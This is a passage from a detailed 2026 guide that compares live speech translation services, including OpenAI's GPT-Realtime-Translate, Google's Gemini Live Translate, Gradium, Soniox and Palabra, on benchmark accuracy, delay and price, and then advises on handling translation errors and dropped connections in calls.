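Both of OpenAI's BLEU wins came on test sets where Google's model did unusually badly. In German, Google's score fell from 43.7 on the 2025 conference talks to 26.1 on the 2026 talks, which have the same format. Missing output, perhaps from a dropped connection, could cause a fall like that, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

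SB Intuitions belongs to SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, and its own model, Hikari, was also in the test. Neither interest has obviously shaped the results. Google's model beat OpenAI's on two of the three measures, and Hikari scored below OpenAI's model on COMET in all 15 comparisons. Hikari beat OpenAI's model on BLEU in every Japanese test, but the researchers say they don't take their BLEU results as evidence that Hikari is better overall.

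### Why COMET and BLEU disagree

COMET penalizes paraphrase less than BLEU does, and OpenAI's model seems to rephrase freely. Gradium found a similar split on different recordings, where OpenAI's model scored below Gradium's on BLEU but about the same on MetricX, a measure similar to COMET.

The same disagreement appears in systems unrelated to OpenAI. *SimPOTrans* (2026), a paper on a new method for training simultaneous translators, reports that its system led on COMET and MetricX at every delay tested, but BLEU scores followed a different pattern.

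The earlier evidence clearly favours COMET for written translation but is less certain for live translation. Doi and colleagues found that COMET gives higher scores to translations that reorder the sentence, and a system that waits longer can reorder more freely. Some of OpenAI's COMET lead may therefore come from waiting two and a half seconds longer.

Huawei's study with professional interpreters was also inconclusive. BLEU came closer than COMET to the interpreters' overall ranking of the systems. But when Yan and colleagues ranked the systems separately on each set of recordings and averaged the agreement, the best version of COMET agreed with the interpreters slightly more than BLEU did, in both directions between English and Chinese. COMET also followed the ratings of individual translations more closely. From Chinese to English, its correlation with the interpreters' ratings was 0.40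 to 0.44, depending on the version, and BLEU's was 0.23.

One of their examples shows where COMET can go wrong. A system shortened a speaker's repeated warning without losing the message. The human raters ranked it first, but two versions of COMET scored a wordier translation from another system higher.

Koshkin and colleagues say human evaluation would best resolve the disagreement in their results, but no published test appears to have had people rate GPT-Realtime-Translate. The Huawei study doesn't name its six systems. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (November 2026), Ding compared English–Chinese interpreting only in finished products that the public can use directly, which excludes GPT-Realtime-Translate because OpenAI sells it to developers through an API.

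Until somebody does that work, the COMET scores are a fairly good reason to shortlist OpenAI's model for English into German or Japanese, but they don't justify skipping the bilingual reviewers, especially if the listeners care about delay.

### Comparison with the IWSLT 2026 systems

For German, the SB Intuitions paper also includes six systems from the 2026 IWSLT competition. Of these, NVIDIA's NeMo and the Polytechnic University of Valencia's MLLP-VRAIN came closest to OpenAI's model or beat it on COMET. Each cell gives the COMET score, then the lag.

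| Test set | OpenAI | NeMo | MLLP-VRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 0.90, 4.5 s | 0.93, 4.4 s | 0.92, 4.4 s |
| MCIF | 0.89, 4.1 s | 0.93, 1.9 s | 0.93, 3.9 s |
| Bloomberg | 0.91, 3.7 s | 0.87, 2.2 s | 0.83, 4.5 s |
| Yodas | 0.87, 5.2 s | 0.79, 6.1 s | 0.63, 4.5 s |

Both research systems beat OpenAI's model on scientific talks but lost to it on the broadcast and the YouTube videos. The reason may be that NeMo, according to *SimPOTrans*, used extra context from PDF documents, which GPT-Realtime-Translate can't accept.

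That is a real disadvantage for a conference organiser. The Bloomberg and Yodas results are more relevant to a company that translates unscripted speech with no documents to read beforehand. In those tests, OpenAI's model had the highest COMET scores of any system.

The SB Intuitions team ran the commercial services itself but copied the competition scores from the organisers' report, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between the two groups could come from differences in scoring. The Yodas gaps are probably too large to come from those differences.

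Research systems can also be much faster. *SimPOTrans* reports a COMET score of 0.87 for English into German on MCIF, without extra documents, at a delay of 1.6 seconds. OpenAI's model scored 0.89 on the same test with a delay of 4.1 seconds. The delays were calculated with different measures (LongYAAL and StreamLAAL), but that probably doesn't explain the whole 2.5-second gap.

### What the SB Intuitions lag includes

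Researchers testing a commercial service can record only when each piece of text arrives. That time includes network delay and any wait on the company's servers, so a slow connection could make the model seem slower than it is.

Koshkin and colleagues estimated this effect by measuring the time between sending the last piece of audio and receiving the last piece of text. The model has no more speech to wait for after the last audio is sent, so they treated this delay as an upper limit on network and server time. The median was about 0.6 seconds, and the 90th percentile was below about one second.

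OpenAI would still be slower than Google in the same 14 comparisons if its lag were a full second shorter and Google's were unchanged. Most of OpenAI's lag therefore comes from how the model works. A developer who moves a server closer to OpenAI's can expect to save a fraction of a second at most.

The 8.7-second lag for Japanese on the YouTube videos is harder to explain. The videos are longer than the conference talks, so the model may have fallen further behind as they went on, but its Japanese lag was only 4.9 seconds on the Bloomberg broadcast, which is longer still. StreamLAAL is also less reliable for Japanese than for other languages, but that hardly explains a gap of almost seven seconds between OpenAI and Google on the same videos. Anyone planning long events in Japanese may want to measure the lag with their own recordings.

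OpenAI's model returns both text and speech, but the test scored only the text because Hikari produces nothing else. A mumbled number or a strange pause in the audio would not have affected the scores. Listeners may also hear the translation later than these figures indicate.

### VoiceFrom's test of five services

VoiceFrom's test measured the delay in the audio. In *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate against four other live translation systems*, Saleh describes running the same recordings in eight language pairs through OpenAI's model, Google Meet, LiveVoice, Palabra and VoiceFrom Pro, which Saleh works on.

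A language model scored accuracy using GEMBA-MQM v2, a newer version of the error-marking method described earlier. It scored every segment ten times, and the software then discarded outliers and took a weighted average of the rest.

VoiceFrom Pro was more accurate than OpenAI's model in six of the eight pairs. OpenAI's model was faster, with a median ear-voice span of 5.4 seconds against 7.3 for VoiceFrom.

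Saleh's summary is unclear about which service was fastest. Saleh writes that OpenAI had "the fastest median latency", but calls Google Meet "fastest overall" in the next line and later repeats that Google was the fastest. Google Meet probably came first, and OpenAI was probably faster than VoiceFrom, whose figure appears beside OpenAI's. Google Meet also had by far the worst accuracy. It may not use the same model as Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, so this result shouldn't count against the Google model in the SB Intuitions test.

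VoiceFrom's six wins in eight pairs could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good and each pair were a coin toss, VoiceFrom would win at least six about 14% of the time (37 of 256 possible outcomes). Saleh says the accuracy gaps were much bigger than the latency gaps, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the summary includes no accuracy scores.

VoiceFrom also had an advantage, even if it acted in good faith. Saleh uses the same test to evaluate VoiceFrom's own system, so the company has had the chance to fix whatever lowers its score, while OpenAI presumably hasn't. However, VoiceFrom has published its test code, as Saleh notes in *Benchmarking five live translation systems with an open-source eval harness*, so a developer can repeat the comparison with other recordings and another judge.

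### Gradium's test of everyday conversation

Gradium used recordings of people chatting about everyday topics such as holidays, work and the weather. The test covered English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Gradium measured average delays of 3.6 seconds for OpenAI, 2.9 for Google and 3.0 for its own service.

By Gradium's own figures, its model beat Google's and OpenAI's on BLEU. On MetricX, which Gradium says is closer to human judgement, it beat Google's and was comparable to OpenAI's. Google's model was slightly faster. These figures don't fully support Gradium's advertised claim of "highest accuracy and lowest latency".

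The SB Intuitions results for Gradium look very different. These are the averages for English into German over the five test sets:

| System | BLEU | COMET | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.8 | 0.89 | 4.3 s |
| Gradium | 25.0 | 0.74 | 4.5 s |

Part of the difference may come from the recordings. Gradium tested casual conversation, while SB Intuitions mostly tested scientific talks full of technical terms. Gradium's service may also be better in language pairs other than English into German, the only pair SB Intuitions tried. Gradium's headline figures are averages over all the languages.

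Gradium also chose the recordings and hasn't released them, so nobody else can check the result. Its service did much worse in a test run by someone else, which makes its lead on BLEU somewhat suspect. The delay ranking is more credible because both tests found Google's model faster than OpenAI's.

Gradium's test is the only one of the three comparisons that clearly includes speech translated into English, which is what the support agent with the German caller would hear. Xue and colleagues found that other systems' delays varied less when translating into English than out of it. If that also holds for OpenAI's model, the long lags in the SB Intuitions table may overstate the agent's delay. They would still be relevant to the customer, who hears English translated into German.

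### BolnaAI's word error rate

The most favorable result comes from a customer quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement. BolnaAI, which builds voice AI for India, said that in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu the model had "12.5% lower Word Error Rates than any other model we tested". The quotation doesn't include the names of the other models or the number of recordings.

Word error rate is a measure for speech recognition. It counts the changes needed to turn a system's text into a correct transcript:

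WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The formula works for transcription because there is usually only one right answer, whereas a translation can have many.

In the earlier phone bill example, the reference is "I did not receive the bill for May". The mistranslation "I did receive the bill for May" omits one of the reference's eight words, so its word error rate is 12.5% (the match with BolnaAI's figure is a coincidence). The correct translation "The May invoice never reached me" would need six words replaced and two added to match the reference, so its word error rate is 100%.

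It is also unclear which text BolnaAI scored. The model can't translate into Tamil or Telugu, so for those languages the company must have scored either a translation from them or the source transcript. If it scored the transcript, the figure measures the separate transcription model that writes it, not the translator.

"12.5% lower" is also ambiguous. If the next-best model got 20% of the words wrong, the phrase would normally mean this one got 17.5% wrong, but some people would use it to mean 7.5%.

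BolnaAI also reported higher task completion and lower fallback rates, but gave no numbers. Companies usually measure these for automated phone agents, so BolnaAI may have tested the model as part of one. The quotation suggests that the model handles regional pronunciation, which is encouraging for developers whose callers speak Indian languages, but it can't show whether an interpreter built on the model would be accurate.

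### Why the delay figures differ

OpenAI's model had an average delay of 3.6 seconds in Gradium's test, a median delay of 5.4 seconds in VoiceFrom's, and a delay of between 3.7 and 8.7 seconds in the SB Intuitions test. All three results can be right because there are several reasonable ways to time a translation.

In an invented example, a speaker starts at 0 seconds, and the first translated sound comes at 2.5 seconds. Later the speaker says "Thursday" between 10.0 and 10.5 seconds. The translated word appears as text at 13.2 seconds, and the voice says it between 14.0 and 14.6. The measured delay depends greatly on which start and end points are chosen.

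| What the tester times | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of speech to first translated sound | 2.5 − 0 | 2.5 s |
| End of the word to arrival of its text | 13.2 − 10.5 | 2.7 s |
| End of the word to start of the spoken translation | 14.0 − 10.5 | 3.5 s |
| Start of the word to start of the spoken translation | 14.0 − 10.0 | 4.0 s |
| Start of the word to end of the spoken translation | 14.6 − 10.0 | 4.6 s |

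VoiceFrom measures delay from the start of the original speech to the start of the translation. Google uses both the 2.5-second and 3.5-second methods, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), but the card gives no results for either. StreamLAAL compares when each word arrives with an ideal schedule, so it doesn't exactly match any row. Gradium doesn't say how it measured delay.

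Measured delay also depends on the recordings. Xue and colleagues used the same method to time Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance, on two sets of recordings. On clips of about 45 seconds translated into English, its average delay was 5.5 to 5.9 seconds, depending on the source language. On ten-minute English talks, the average ranged from 5.3 seconds into Chinese to 9.4 seconds into Japanese. The short exchanges in Gradium's conversations may similarly have given OpenAI's model less time to fall behind.

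*Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025), ByteDance's own paper, uses three seconds as the typical delay of a human interpreter. OpenAI's model had a longer delay in all three tests.

VoiceFrom's figure of 5.4 seconds is probably the best starting point for a spoken product, because it measures what listeners hear. It would exceed the hypothetical phone company's 4-second limit. In a two-way call, the delay occurs once in each direction, so a customer who asks a question would wait nearly 11 seconds longer for the answer than without translation.

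### Reports of delays under 100 milliseconds

Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Splits Realtime Voice Into Three Distinct API Models* gives a much lower delay, less than 100 milliseconds, and attributes it to OpenAI's specifications. OpenAI's announcement gives no delay in milliseconds. The article also says OpenAI hadn't disclosed its prices, but they are in the announcement.

The number can't be the translation lag. GPT-Realtime-Translate processes audio in 200-millisecond frames, so 100 milliseconds after someone starts to speak, it hasn't received its first full frame. Even a short word such as "Tuesday" takes longer than 100 milliseconds to say. The number may be the time audio takes to cross the network, which Microsoft puts at about 100 milliseconds for a WebRTC connection.

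Tech Jacks Solutions advises readers not to promise this speed to customers. The shortest published average delay for the model, Gradium's 3.6 seconds, is 36 times as long.

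## Choosing among competing live translation services

Google's Gemini Live Translate is the closest competitor to GPT-Realtime-Translate. Both translate speech from more than 70 languages while the speaker is talking, but Google's model can also output speech in more than 70, while OpenAI's is limited to 13. Smaller companies compete on lower prices or on features OpenAI leaves out, such as a choice of voice or a glossary. A company that needs translation only in its own meetings may not have to build anything.

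### Google's Gemini Live Translate

Google launched Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026 and offered it to developers as a public preview, according to the launch post, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Gemini 4 Live Translate followed within six months, on 2 December.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists 76 target languages. They include all 13 of OpenAI's, plus Polish, Ukrainian, Turkish and Arabic, so the model covers the languages needed in the earlier examples of the Polish customer, the Polish–Ukrainian call and the hospital. Brazilian and European Portuguese have separate codes. Chinese also has two codes, but they distinguish simplified from traditional writing, and Cantonese isn't listed.

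Google's live translation model shares many of GPT-Realtime-Translate's limits. According to Google's developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the model accepts only audio and supports neither tools nor instructions, so it can't follow a glossary. Each session has one target language, so a two-way call needs two sessions.

The `echoTargetLanguage` setting, which has no equivalent at OpenAI, controls what happens when someone is already speaking the target language. By default, the model stays silent, and the application can play the original voice. If the developer turns the setting on, the model repeats the speech, and background noise or music may cause artifacts in the audio.

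A developer who switches from OpenAI to Gemini also has to change the format of the input audio. Gemini takes 16,000 samples a second instead of OpenAI's 24,000, and Google recommends sending the audio in 100-millisecond chunks. If old code sends 24,000 samples a second labelled as 16,000, the model receives the speech at two-thirds of its real speed. Both services return translated audio at 24,000 samples a second.

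Google's price list from August 2026 charges separately for the audio going in and the audio coming out. Each second counts as 25 tokens, or 1,500 a minute, so a minute of continuous speech and its translation costs:

- Input: 1,500 × $3.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.00525
- Output: 1,500 × $21 / 1,000,000 = $0.0315
- Total: $0.03675, or about $2.21 an hour

That is slightly more than OpenAI's $2.04, but most of it is the charge for output. If Gemini sends no audio while nobody is talking, a silent hour costs about $0.32, and Gemini is cheaper if translated speech fills less than about 91% of the session. The four-person meeting from the cost section would then cost about $6.30 an hour instead of $16.32. Google doesn't say whether the model fills pauses with silent audio, which would count as output, so a developer should check the bill for a test call with long pauses before relying on this saving.

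The free tier is useful for trying the model, but Google uses the data people send there to improve its products. Google doesn't use paid-tier data this way, so the paid tier is the right one for real customer calls.

It isn't clear whether Gemini 3.5 is a finished release. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* lists it as generally available, but Google Cloud's documentation lists it as a preview, and the model's name still ends in "-preview". It is safer to assume it is a preview, which Google may change before releasing a stable version. Google Cloud lists only a "global" region for it, so the French hospital gets no more control over where its patients' speech goes than it had through Microsoft.

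### What changed in Gemini 4

Gemini 4 starts speaking sooner but then stays further behind. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports the results of Google's own test, which used 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs:

- The first translated sound came after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20 with Gemini 3.5.
- The average lag between the end of a word and the start of its translation rose from 4.00 seconds to 4.81.
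- An automated quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 out of 1.

The model may first output words that are unlikely to need correction, then wait longer before translating the rest. That would fit the higher quality score, but the three averages can't prove it.

For a support agent, the second figure matters more than the first. A quick start reassures the agent that the line works, but the agent can't answer until the important word arrives. VoiceFrom measured the 5.4-second delay for OpenAI's model from the start of each phrase, so a fair comparison has to add the length of a word, perhaps 0.4 seconds, to Google's figure. That brings Google's delay to about 5.2 seconds, only slightly shorter than OpenAI's. The recordings were different, and one figure is a mean and the other a median, so this comparison can't establish which model is faster. Google's clear lead on delay in the published tests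 was with Gemini 3.5, and a buyer can't assume that Gemini 4 kept it.

The 0.39-second figure in some launch coverage is the response time of Gemini 4 Live, Google's conversational assistant, not a measure of translation speed.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announces more than 2,000 voices. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports that developers can use these preset voices with both models and that Google improved echo reduction, which should help callers who use a speakerphone. The August price list is older than Gemini 4, so developers will need to look up the new model's price before they budget for it.

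### Gradium, Soniox and Palabra

Gradium translates only between English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese, in all 20 directions. Its main attraction is the choice of voice. The developer must specify a voice for every translation, either one from Gradium's catalogue or a clone of a particular person's, so a company can keep the same voice on its phone line in every language.

Gradium's service uses two models. The first translates speech directly into text in another language, and the second reads that text aloud. A developer can also buy the first model alone, correct the product names in its text and send the result to a speech synthesiser. Gradium's launch post gives no price.

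Soniox translates between more than 60 languages and returns the source text, the translation and speaker labels in one stream. Its two-way mode handles both languages of a conversation over a single connection. This mode is most useful when two people share one device, such as a tablet at a hotel's front desk. On a phone call, the two sides already arrive separately, so the mode saves little work, and mixing them would bring back the problem of overlapping speech.

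Soniox's *Compare real-time speech translation APIs on your own audio* lists its own service at about $0.18 an hour for translation into text and about $0.88 for translation into speech, compared with $2.04 for OpenAI and $2.21 for Gemini. The OpenAI and Gemini figures match those companies' own price lists. The Soniox figures are estimates because Soniox charges by the token. Speech output adds $0.70 an hour for a separate text-to-speech model. That estimate is based on 1,000 characters a minute, so translating a fast speaker will cost more.

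Soniox also says that Gemini 3.5 has trouble with accents, language switching, and letters and numbers. Google acknowledges that heavy accents and rapid switches can confuse Gemini's language detection, but says this should affect only the source transcript, not the translation. Soniox gives no test results for its claim about letters and numbers. Anyone whose callers read out booking codes can test that claim with a few dozen recordings.

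Palabra comes closest to offering everything OpenAI's model lacks. Palabra's *Real-Time AI Translator for Live Voice & Audio* advertises more than 60 languages, business glossaries, speaker labels, a voice library and automatic cloning of the speaker's voice. The service accepts WebRTC and WebSocket connections and offers private servers in the customer's region. It is a cascade that Palabra runs behind one interface.

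Palabra's advertised delay of less than one second needs the same scepticism as the 100-millisecond figure for OpenAI. Palabra may be counting only the processing time after the words have arrived. A developer can find out how long listeners wait by rerunning VoiceFrom's test, which included Palabra.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate-Flash and ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 are worth testing when Chinese is one of the languages. ByteDance designed its model to translate between Chinese and English in a copy of the speaker's voice. In Xue and colleagues' test, the model had a long lag when translating English into Japanese, which is a reason to be careful about using it for other language pairs.

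### Products that need no development

Google Meet's speech translation changed so much during 2026 that older reviews are of little use. In June it handled five languages and translated only to and from English. In October, Google (2026) announced that it had expanded the feature to 63 languages with automatic detection. Participants turn it on for themselves, choose their own language and get both audio and captions (Steele, 2026). Nobody has to count sessions or write code to route the audio.

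In December Google began moving Meet to Gemini 4 Live Translate. *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026), from the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch, reports a wait of less than two seconds for the first sound, which is different from the lag during the meeting. McNeal reports that Google AI subscribers get the new model first and that business and Workspace customers get it a little later. VoiceFrom found Meet fast but very inaccurate, though that finding probably describes a version that Google has since replaced.

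Microsoft Teams, Zoom and DeepL Voice compete with Meet. Teams has an Interpreter agent that speaks the translation, while Zoom and DeepL Voice started with translated captions. Most companies already pay for one meeting service and won't move everyone to another just for translation, so it makes sense for them to try what their own service offers. A plan may still not suit them if it includes only captions, excludes guests from outside the company, or doesn't offer speech in the language they need.

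A company that wants translation inside its own app or phone line needs one of the developer interfaces, not any of these products.

### The services side by side

"Ask" marks a point to settle with the provider before buying. The last column gives the month of the information.

| Service | Target languages | Output | Voice | Speaker labels | Two-way mode | Price per hour | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
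| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 13 | Speech and text | No choice | No | No, two sessions | $2.04 | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 76 | Speech and text | Imitates the speaker | No | No, two sessions | About $2.21 | Aug–Sept 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | 70+ | Speech | 2,000+ presets | Ask | Ask | Ask | Dec 2026 |
| Gradium | 5 | Speech or text | Catalogue or clone | Ask | Ask | Ask | 2026 |
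| Soniox | 60+ | Text, with speech as an extra | Ask | Yes | Yes | About $0.18 for text, $0.88 for speech | June 2026 |
| Palabra | 60+ | Speech | Library or clone | Yes | Ask | Ask | Oct 2026 |
| Google Meet | 63 | Speech and captions | Ask | Ask | Yes, each person picks a language | Part of a subscription | Dec 2026 |

### What a home-made cascade still offers

A developer can also build a cascade from separate speech recognition, translation and text-to-speech models, mainly to check the text passed between them. Suppose a caller says *vierundfünfzig Euro* (54 euros) and the translation model writes "45 euros". The application can compare the numbers in the two texts and hold the sentence back before it is spoken. With GPT-Realtime-Translate, the audio may already be playing by the time anyone notices the error.

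The text stage can also use a glossary, a list of the day's speakers or the slides of a talk. Developers can choose each part of a cascade to suit the languages they need. If the best speech recogniser for Slovak comes from one company and the best Arabic voice from another, a cascade can use both.

Cost is no longer much of a reason to choose one service over another. In June 2026 LiveKit, a platform for live audio applications, listed multilingual speech recognition with Deepgram's Nova-3 at $0.0092 a minute. The other two prices below are Google's. The calculation assumes ten sentences a minute, each sent with 1,000 tokens of instructions and glossary and translated into 25 tokens.

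- Recognition: $0.0092
- Translation with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: (10,000 × $0.30 + 250 × $2.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.0036
- Speech with Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS: 1,500 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.03
- Total: $0.0428, or about $2.57 an hour

Spoken output accounts for 70% of that cost. Captions alone cost about $0.77 an hour. The organizer of an event in several languages also pays for speech recognition only once, because every translation starts from the same transcript.

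The main drawback of waiting for a sentence to end before translating it is delay. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a sentence lasts four seconds, the recogniser takes another 0.5 seconds to finalise the text, the translation takes 0.6 seconds and the voice takes 0.3 seconds to start. The listener hears the first word 5.4 seconds after the speaker began, whereas a simultaneous system could have started after two or three seconds.

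A developer can shorten the wait by translating before the sentence ends, but speech recognisers often revise their latest words, and a wrong number can't be retracted once it has been spoken aloud. The application needs a rule for when text is stable enough to speak, such as waiting until two successive versions match. This rule adds back some of the delay, and someone has to tune it for each language.

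Using three suppliers also takes more upkeep, because each has its own prices, outages and retirement schedule. A supplier can retire a part at short notice, as OpenAI will with its text-to-speech models, and the company has to rerun the golden set whenever any part changes. A company with only one engineer to spare would probably do better with Palabra, which still offers a glossary but maintains the parts itself. The company could then no longer inspect the text before the voice reads it, unless Palabra can offer that too.

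### A Spanish–English support line

For a company that takes 1,000 six-minute calls a day between Spanish-speaking customers and English-speaking agents, the choice depends on price, quality and reliability, because every service in the table covers both languages.

GPT-Realtime-Translate would cost $408 a day. Gemini 3.5 would cost about $252 if one person is always speaking and the silent side produces no output. Soniox, with a separate stream for each side of the call, would cost about $106 (200 hours of translation at $0.18 an hour and 100 hours of speech at $0.70 an hour).

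The company should start with GPT-Realtime-Translate. It is generally available, both languages are among its 13, and it did well on MetricX in Gradium's test of everyday conversation. Google still labels Gemini 3.5 a preview, which makes it hard to recommend for a line that has to work every morning, and Gemini 4 is only days old.

But Soniox's lower price would save about $300 a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days, far more than it costs to have bilingual reviewers score a second service. None of the published comparisons of OpenAI's model included Soniox, so they don't show whether customers would understand its translations. The company should therefore run the same recorded calls through Soniox and switch if it passes.

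The plan would change if product names turn out to cause most of the errors, because Palabra's glossary would then be worth more than the saving. It would also change if the company wants customers to hear its own brand voice, in which case Gradium is the obvious candidate.

### A conference with Polish and Arabic listeners

GPT-Realtime-Translate can't produce speech in Polish or Arabic, so an organiser with English speakers on stage needs another service. Gemini and Palabra list both languages. Soniox may cover them too, but the organiser would need to check that it offers a good voice for each and not only text.

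For a conference on a general subject, Gemini Live Translate is the simplest choice. At Gemini 3.5's price, two sessions, one translating into Polish and one into Arabic, cost at most $4.41 an hour, however many people listen. When a panel member answers in Polish, the Polish session is silent by default, and the application can switch its listeners to the original sound. The Arabic session translates the answer, but the English-speaking audience needs a third session. Organisers often forget the English session because the talks are all scheduled in English.

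Google lists only one version of Arabic. Spoken Arabic differs greatly between Morocco and Iraq, so a few of the expected listeners should hear a sample before the organiser commits to the service.

For a medical or engineering conference, where mistranslating a drug name is worse than translating it late, the organiser should try Palabra with a glossary or build a cascade that also reads the slides. At the prices above, a cascade with one recogniser and two spoken translations costs about $4.58 an hour, almost the same as Gemini. If the audience is happy to read, captions in both languages cost about $0.98 an hour and avoid the need to choose which variety of Arabic the voice speaks. The caption display has to handle Arabic's right-to-left script, including lines that contain an English product name.

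If the conference also needs French and German, the organiser could use OpenAI's model for those two languages, but would then have to prepare the same audio in two formats and rehearse how to handle two kinds of failure. One supplier is enough unless OpenAI's French and German translations are noticeably better in the rehearsal.

### A video service that keeps the speaker's own voice

OpenAI's model is unsuitable here too, because nobody can choose its voice. Google says that Gemini 3.5 preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, but its developer guide warns that the voice can shift after a long pause, take on the wrong gender because of how the speech starts, or stay stuck on one voice when several people talk quickly. Google DeepMind (2026) again listed inconsistent voices as a known limitation in August. Voice changes that would only be a distraction in a phone call would ruin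 a video whose viewers know the presenter.

Gradium avoids this by using a voice clone that the developer prepares in advance. The voice doesn't depend on the last few seconds of sound, so a long pause shouldn't change it. With two presenters, the service should send each microphone's audio to its own stream with its own clone. Gradium is the best option to try first for live programmes in its five languages.

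For other languages, Palabra's automatic cloning is the first option to test, then Gemini 4. Google claims that the new model leads on similarity to the speaker and on consistency, the two points where its predecessor was weak. A 30-minute recording with long pauses and two presenters of different genders would test this claim properly. Google also puts an inaudible watermark, SynthID, in the audio its models generate, which helps a service that wants its dubbed track to be identifiable as AI-generated.

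Much of a video service's catalogue is recorded, so it doesn't need simultaneous translation, which produces worse wording in return for speed. The service can instead run a cascade over the whole recording, have an editor correct the translated text, and have a cloned voice read it once. The presenters should hear the result and agree to the use of their voices before the service releases it.

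## Handling errors, safeguards and duties to users

When GPT-Realtime-Translate makes a mistake in a two-way call, often neither person can tell. An English-speaking agent and a German-speaking customer, for example, don't understand each other's language, and the translated voice sounds equally confident whether a number is right or wrong. The application therefore has to help both people notice problems and recover from them.

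### Wrong details in a fluent voice

Speakers often first notice a mistranslated detail when a reply doesn't fit. For example, a customer says they paid *fünfzehn* (15) euros, the agent hears "fifty", and the two start arguing about the wrong amount.

If the application shows both transcripts, even an agent who reads no German can notice "15" in one and "50" in the other. The application can also compare the numbers itself and highlight any that differ. Matching numbers don't prove that the translation is right, because the transcription model could make the same mistake.

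The transcript may also leave out words the listener heard. In the forum thread *Bug Report*, a developer using gpt-realtime-2 through Microsoft's cloud described the model suddenly speaking nonsense. The logged transcript stopped mid-sentence, but the participant heard the rest. That is a different model, but a company investigating a complaint about a translated call would be wise to listen to the audio.

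Reading details back is a stronger check. Suppose a customer says *fünfzehn* (fifteen) and the agent hears "fifty". When the agent asks, "You paid fifty euros, is that right?", the customer hears *fünfzig* and objects. The mistake goes unnoticed only if the second translation reverses it. Saying numbers digit by digit ("one, five") and dates with their weekday makes a mix-up less likely. For a price or an appointment, the company can also send a text message from a template in the customer's language, with the details taken from its own records.

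### A voice that misrepresents the speaker

In the opening post of the forum thread *Gpt-realtime-translate bugs & feedback*, a developer praised the model's speed and accuracy but reported problems with its voice. About every 30 to 45 seconds, the voice became excited and almost yelled, although the speaker was calm. At other times it went quiet and fuzzy, or seemed to change into another person's voice. This is a single undated report, so it can't show how common these problems are.

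Fora Soft writes that the model's voice follows the speaker's tone, pitch and style, and changes when someone else starts talking. A fault in that adaptation could explain the developer's experience, but OpenAI's announcement and translation guide don't mention the feature.

On a support line, this fault could make a polite customer sound furious. Playing the original voice quietly under the translation lets the agent hear the customer's real tone. OpenAI recommends giving users controls for the original audio, the translated audio, subtitles, mute and volume. A limiter, which caps loudness, protects headset users from sudden peaks but doesn't correct the tone.

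The same developer found words run together in the transcript, such as "camewhen", and traced the missing spaces to the API. An application can therefore show these errors even if it joins the transcript deltas correctly. A text model could repair a saved transcript, but using one on live captions would add delay to fix a minor flaw.

A translation's wording can also misrepresent the speaker. Haznitrama and Oh tested ten text translation setups on conversations. Every setup was best at preserving the content, worse at preserving the speaker's purpose and worst at fitting the social situation. On a set of difficult examples, seven of the setups passed 36% of the checks when told only to translate, and 51% when also given the context and notes on both cultures. The study didn't test GPT-Realtime-Translate, which has no field for such notes. Support agents should know that a sentence may sound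 blunt because of the translation, and ask about it before they react.

### Delays that make people talk over each other

Google's Meet team found that a delay of two to three seconds works best in conversation, according to Fora Soft. Shorter delays made the translation hard to understand, and longer ones felt unnatural. With the 5.4-second delay that VoiceFrom measured for OpenAI's model, a call could go like this:

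| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent finishes a question. |
| 5.4 s | The customer hears the end of it. |
| 6 s | The customer starts a long answer in German. |
| 9 s | The agent, who has heard nothing, asks "Are you still there?" |
| 11.4 s | The agent hears the start of the answer. |
| 14.4 s | The customer hears "Are you still there?" and stops mid-sentence. |

If the agent could hear the original audio, they would have heard the German voice at six seconds and not asked the second question. A "customer speaking" light on the agent's screen gives the same warning, and the application can turn it on based on the sound level without waiting for the model. It also helps to tell both people at the start to ask one question at a time and wait for the translation to finish.

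If translated audio piles up in the playback queue, the application should show that the translation is delayed so the speaker can pause. Discarding the oldest audio would reduce the delay faster, but it could remove a word such as "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Dropped and frozen connections

A dropped connection sounds like a pause to a listener. OpenAI tells developers to show when a session is reconnecting, delayed or unavailable. In a two-way call, the agent's screen needs a separate status for each direction. If only the session translating the agent's speech into German fails, the agent still hears the customer as usual and may keep talking to a customer who hears no translation.

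A WebSocket that closes without `session.closed` is easy to detect, but a frozen session is harder to detect because the connection stays open. In the forum thread *REALTIME API BUG*, which predates GPT-Realtime-Translate, a developer described a voice-agent session that answered several times and then stopped responding while the browser kept sending audio.

An application can detect a freeze in a translation session by counting the seconds of speech, excluding silence, that it has sent since the last translated text arrived. Fifteen seconds is a reasonable starting limit because it is well above the usual lag, and a team can adjust it after reviewing its own calls. A speaker who switches to the target language could cause a false alarm if the model then outputs nothing.

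Once the application detects a failure, it can recover in four steps:

1. Play a recorded notice to each person in their own language, and raise the original voice to full volume. The notice has to exist beforehand, because the translator isn't available to translate it.
2. Open a new session with the same settings. If that fails, try again after one second, then two, then four. Varying the waits slightly keeps hundreds of calls from reconnecting at the same instant after an outage. A browser may need a new client secret.
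3. Ask the speaker to repeat the last sentence, and mark the gap in the transcript. Replaying stored audio would spare them the trouble, but the new session would start several seconds behind.
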